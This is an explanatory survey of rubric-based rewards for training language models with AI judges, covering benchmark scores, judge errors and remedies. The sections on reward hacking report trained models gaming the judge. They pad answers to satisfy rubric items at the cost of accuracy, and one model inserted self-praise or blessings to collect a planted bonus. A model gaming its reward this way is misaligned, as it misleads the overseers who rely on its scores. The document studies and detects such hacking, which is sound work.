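*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned rubrics written for individual questions into a reward for reinforcement learning. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Without this information, a judge might give a higher grade to an answer that recommends the full 780.

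Three items adapted from this question's rubric show how it helps. Answer A calculates 780 and recommends giving the full amount. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation.

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains that a partial correction is safer at first | 4 | not met | met |

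reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

Answer A earns 5/14, or 0.36, and Answer B earns 9/14, or 0.64. To rank them correctly, the judge only has to find a number and an explanation in the text. Gunjal and colleagues make it a design rule that a judge should be able to check each item without knowing the field. Whoever writes the rubric still has to know the right dose, and a wrong item can do the same harm as a wrong entry in an answer key.

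The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In the runs with a rubric, the judge read all the items and gave one overall score, which worked better than a weighted sum of scores for each item.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
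| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

These gains may be somewhat inflated. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the trained models may partly have learned to cover the kinds of points that rubrics list. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the test grader. Training with rubrics improved on training with the judge's unaided scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, where the answers are fixed.

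The items also have to be specific. Using the same general items for every question, such as "response contains correct information", worked less well. To apply an item like that, the judge still has to determine for itself whether the information is correct.

### When a model writes the rubric

HealthBench contains about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, and few developers could afford to commission that many for a training set. The cheapest alternative is to have the judge write its own rubric. In the method described in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge reads only the question, identifies the task, outlines what a strong answer should cover and where answers are likely to fail, and then writes four to seven questions for checking an answer.

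A judge that writes its own rubric can only draw on what it knows. If it mistakes Hue for the capital of South Vietnam, it could write the item "Does the response name Hue?" and then apply it perfectly. Commit-first judging has the same limit.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse judges' self-written rubrics are than experts' rubrics. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them chosen because the worse answer looked better, for instance by being longer or sounding more confident. Experts wrote a rubric for each pair without seeing the answers. Most ordinary judges without a rubric chose the better answer 40 to 47% of the time, less often than by guessing. Systems that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%, and the experts' rubrics raised accuracy by a further 27 points. Using more computation helped much less with self-written rubrics than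 with the experts'.

Missing facts probably explain only part of this gap. In one of the paper's examples, a walking tour for elderly people should include rest breaks. A model presumably has this information but may still leave it out of its criteria.

Access to reference answers seems to matter more than the strength of the model that writes the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues got scores between 31.1% and 34.2% from rubrics that six models wrote without reference answers. The models ranged from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o. Rubrics by OpenAI's o3-mini led to scores of 32.4% without reference answers and 35.9% with them.

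The same question is open in law. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) calls expert rubrics the bottleneck and reports that model-written ones have fallen short so far. But those models wrote their rubrics without a reference solution, so the results may understate what models can do.

Clearer wording doesn't replace expertise either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote the criteria that five judges disagreed on, without using any human grades. The judges then agreed more often with each other, but no more often with people.

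### Satisfying the rubric without answering better

A trained model can exploit the judge's mistakes in applying a rubric or gaps in the rubric itself. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Every 25 steps, three leading models graded the answers against the same rubrics.

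The table covers items that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and shows the share that all three leading models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Most of these mistakes happened because the judge didn't read carefully. It accepted an answer that met only one of two requirements in a rubric item, credited a claim that the answer never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. A judge with a rubric therefore needs to know less about the subject, but it still has to read just as carefully.

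Using a better judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. After training on medical questions with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers in 85.8% of cases when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers in 78.4% of cases when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

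This is probably because 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on whether statements were true or the answer avoided something undesirable. In the bicarbonate example, an answer could meet all three items, add that the patient needs no further blood tests, and still earn the full reward. To object to that addition, the judge would need medical knowledge that the rubric does not supply.

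This explanation is based on a correlation, and language models also gave the verdicts without rubrics. Adding items about errors may not be enough, because someone has to foresee those errors. When Gunjal and colleagues removed such items from their model-written rubrics, the HealthBench score did not change.

Researchers rarely know a judge's biases in advance, which makes it hard to tell when a model begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to the reward. They raised the reward by 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as praise for itself or a phrase of blessing. This bonus was as large as the rubric score an answer had to exceed to count as successful.

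Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. Its total reward kept rising while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. Exploitation began as early as step 68 for blessings in medical answers and as late as step 478 for self-praise in an instruction-following test. It began sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature, perhaps because training then reinforced the feature along with answer quality. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training without a planted bias, and 36.1% after training with the bonus for self-praise.

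Some remedies change the rubric. The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random items at each training step, so the model trains on a slightly different rubric each time. This cannot add a criterion that nobody thought of. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This difference shrinks while the model is still learning what the rubric rewards. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the rubric scores given by the leading models peaked, while the scores given by GPT-4o-mini kept rising. But because this sign is based on the rubric, it cannot detect anything the rubric leaves out.

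### Lists of typical errors

Instead of describing a good answer, a rubric can list the mistakes that models tend to make in a subject. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, built such lists from a small number of solved problems:

1. Qwen3-4B attempted problems with known answers until the researchers had 200 wrong solutions.
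2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared these solutions with the right answers. It described each error, explained how to recognise it, and gave it a keyword for the type of problem where it can occur.
3. During training, a judge based on Amazon's Nova Lite chose the keywords that fitted a new solution and checked only the errors listed under them. A solution earned 1 if none of the errors applied and 0 otherwise.

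The researchers compared this reward with a plain judge and, in mathematics, also with an answer key. The second column of results shows how often the model wrote a software fix that ran without crashing, whether or not the fix solved the problem.

| Reward | Mathematics problems solved | Software fixes that ran |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5.5% | 0% |
| Plain judge | 10.5% | 2.5% |
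| Judge with the error list | 15.2% | 20.0% |
| Answer key | 16.1% | not tested |

In mathematics, the error list closed most of the gap between the plain judge and the answer key. On the 340-problem test, the list led to about 16 more solved problems than the plain judge, and the answer key led to about three more than the list. In software, only two of the 80 fixes (2.5%) were correct.

Each figure is the best result at any point in training. A developer needs labelled problems to find that point, and the figure would not show a later collapse. The result also depended on more human work than the 200 solutions, because every version of the model had first trained on about 1,600 problems with worked solutions. A stronger model than the judge wrote the list, so some of the knowledge came from that model.

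An error list works well for subjects where the same mistakes recur. A warning about dropped cases applies to thousands of mathematics problems, but a note that models confuse Hue with Saigon helps only with questions about South Vietnam.

### Training a judge on graded work

To train a judge, a developer gives it solutions or steps with known grades and adjusts its weights until its own grades come closer to them. If the examples come in pairs, with one sound and one flawed solution to the same problem, training can minimise

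loss = ln(1 + e^(score of the flawed solution − score of the sound one))

A judge that gives the sound solution and the flawed one the same score has a loss of 0.69. If it gives the sound solution 0.9 and the flawed one 0.3, the loss falls to 0.44. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the two scores apart.

Grades are the expensive part of training a judge. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) avoids human grading by using puzzles that a planning program can solve. The program grades each step by its effect on the puzzle. A move that the rules forbid gets 0. A move that makes the goal unreachable, such as pushing a box into the wrong corner in the puzzle Sokoban, gets 0.25. A move that the solver later has to undo gets 0.5, a harmless detour gets 0.75, and a move that is part of a best solution gets 1.

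This produced almost a million graded steps from 14,714 puzzles. Adding them to existing sets of graded mathematics steps improved the resulting judges on tests of mathematical reasoning, and especially on tests of other reasoning. The judges probably learned to check more carefully whether each step follows from the rules, since the puzzles contain no facts about the world for them to learn.

### When every answer gets the same score

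In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to score reasoning that another model has to use. In their method, TraceLift, the model being trained writes only the reasoning. A second model, the executor, stays fixed during training and turns this reasoning into an answer or a program. The result is then checked against an answer key or a set of tests.

reward = 0.5 × result + 0.5 × quality × uplift

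The result is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Quality is the judge's score for the reasoning, from 0 to 1. Uplift is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, each measured over three attempts. Suppose the executor succeeds once in three attempts without the reasoning and every time with it, for an uplift of 0.67. Reasoning with a quality of 0.9 earns 0.80, while reasoning with a quality of 0.3 earns 0.60.

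The researchers trained the judge on 6,000 problems, each with sound reasoning and several copies of it containing a planted error. They then compared rewards for Qwen2.5-7B on programming tasks.

| Reward | Average score on four programming tests |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Result only | 52.3% |
| Result and quality, without uplift | 51.6% |
| Full reward, untrained judge | 51.5% |
| Full reward, trained judge | 54.9% |

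The untrained judge, a general model given the same rubric, gave the top score to 573 of 600 pieces of reasoning. GRPO compares answers only within their group, so when every answer in a group gets a quality score of 1, only the result and the uplift affect their ranking. At the judge's rate of top scores, this would happen in about 69% of groups of eight if the lower scores were distributed at random.

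The trained judge restored those differences, and the gains extended to two other models and to mathematics. But TraceLift needs an answer or a test for every training problem, so it shows that a trained judge can add to an answer key but doesn't show that it can replace one.

### Whether training adds knowledge

Han and colleagues' judge ranked sound reasoning above flawed reasoning 99% of the time on new problems. They came from the same school mathematics set as many of its training examples, and the researchers had planted the same seven kinds of error in them. This is good evidence that the judge learned to notice such errors, but it doesn't show how the judge would grade an unfamiliar subject.

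Pisano and Navigli went a little further by keeping one kind of puzzle out of training, but the rules of that puzzle were still in the problem. They also cite evidence that existing step graders do poorly outside mathematics, particularly on common-sense questions.

Xu, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to run code, and it improved far more on mathematics than on graduate-level science, which fits this pattern. Gadetsky and colleagues trained step graders without any labels, so the training can only have improved how the model used what it already knew.

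In principle, labels can teach a judge individual facts. Training might also help a judge recall facts already in its weights, as it did for the models that Yang and colleagues trained to answer factual questions. None of these experiments tested whether training improves a judge's recall, or used a trained judge as the reward in a subject where it was known to lack the facts.

### Judge accuracy and the results of training

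Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that choosing the judge that agrees most often with experts does not always produce the best trained model. They used Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science rubrics to train two models of about 1.5 billion parameters, and compared yes-or-no verdicts on each item with ratings from 0 to 10.

Ratings can separate answers that would otherwise tie. Suppose two answers to the bicarbonate question both meet the first two items, and one also half explains the third. A yes-or-no judge gives both answers 10/14, or 0.71. A judge that rates the half explanation 5 out of 10 raises that answer's score to 12/14, or 0.86, so GRPO can reinforce it over the other.

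Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings and led to a higher score in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with gpt-oss-20b, the stronger of the two judges. But when measured against the grades of three larger models, this judge's ratings were less accurate than its yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings.

The contrast is weaker than it seems. Many differences in the training results were small, such as 0.269 against 0.261 on HealthBench. The two accuracy figures also measure slightly different things, because a rating gets partial credit for being close.

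The number of ties did not reliably predict the results either. In one medical setting, gpt-oss-20b gave the whole group identical rewards 38.8% of the time when it returned only verdicts, and 6.2% of the time when it explained them first. But the trained models scored almost the same on HealthBench (0.262 and 0.261). In a science setting, having a 3-billion-parameter judge grade all the items at once raised the share of groups with identical rewards from 2.6% to 33.8%, and the score on new questions fell from 0.516 to 0.494.

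Finer scores can also do harm when the judge does not know the subject. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong. A yes-or-no judge that rejects them all leaves the trained model unchanged. But if a judge rates seven of them 3 and the most convincing one 4, the most convincing answer gets an advantage of +2.65. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this is the same advantage that a wrongly accepted answer received in the earlier example.

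### What each remedy needs from people

| Remedy | What people supply | What the judge still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric written by experts | criteria for every question | read carefully and notice false claims that no item covers |
| Rubric that a model writes from reference answers | a correct answer to every question | the same |
| Rubric that the judge writes alone | nothing | know what a right answer contains |
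| List of typical errors | answers to a few hundred problems in each subject | recognise a listed error in new work |
| Training on puzzle steps | the rules of the puzzles | know any facts that the task requires |
| TraceLift | sound examples of reasoning, and an answer or test for every training problem | tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning |

A rubric made from reference answers takes no more human work than an answer key. In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, using such rubrics scored 4.2 points higher than giving the judge the reference answer directly. So a developer who already has good answers to open-ended questions can probably get more out of those answers by turning them into rubrics.

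Error lists need far fewer answers, but the evidence for them comes from mathematics and programming, where a judge can find many mistakes by checking the work itself. On factual questions, the remedies that require little human input give the judge few new facts.
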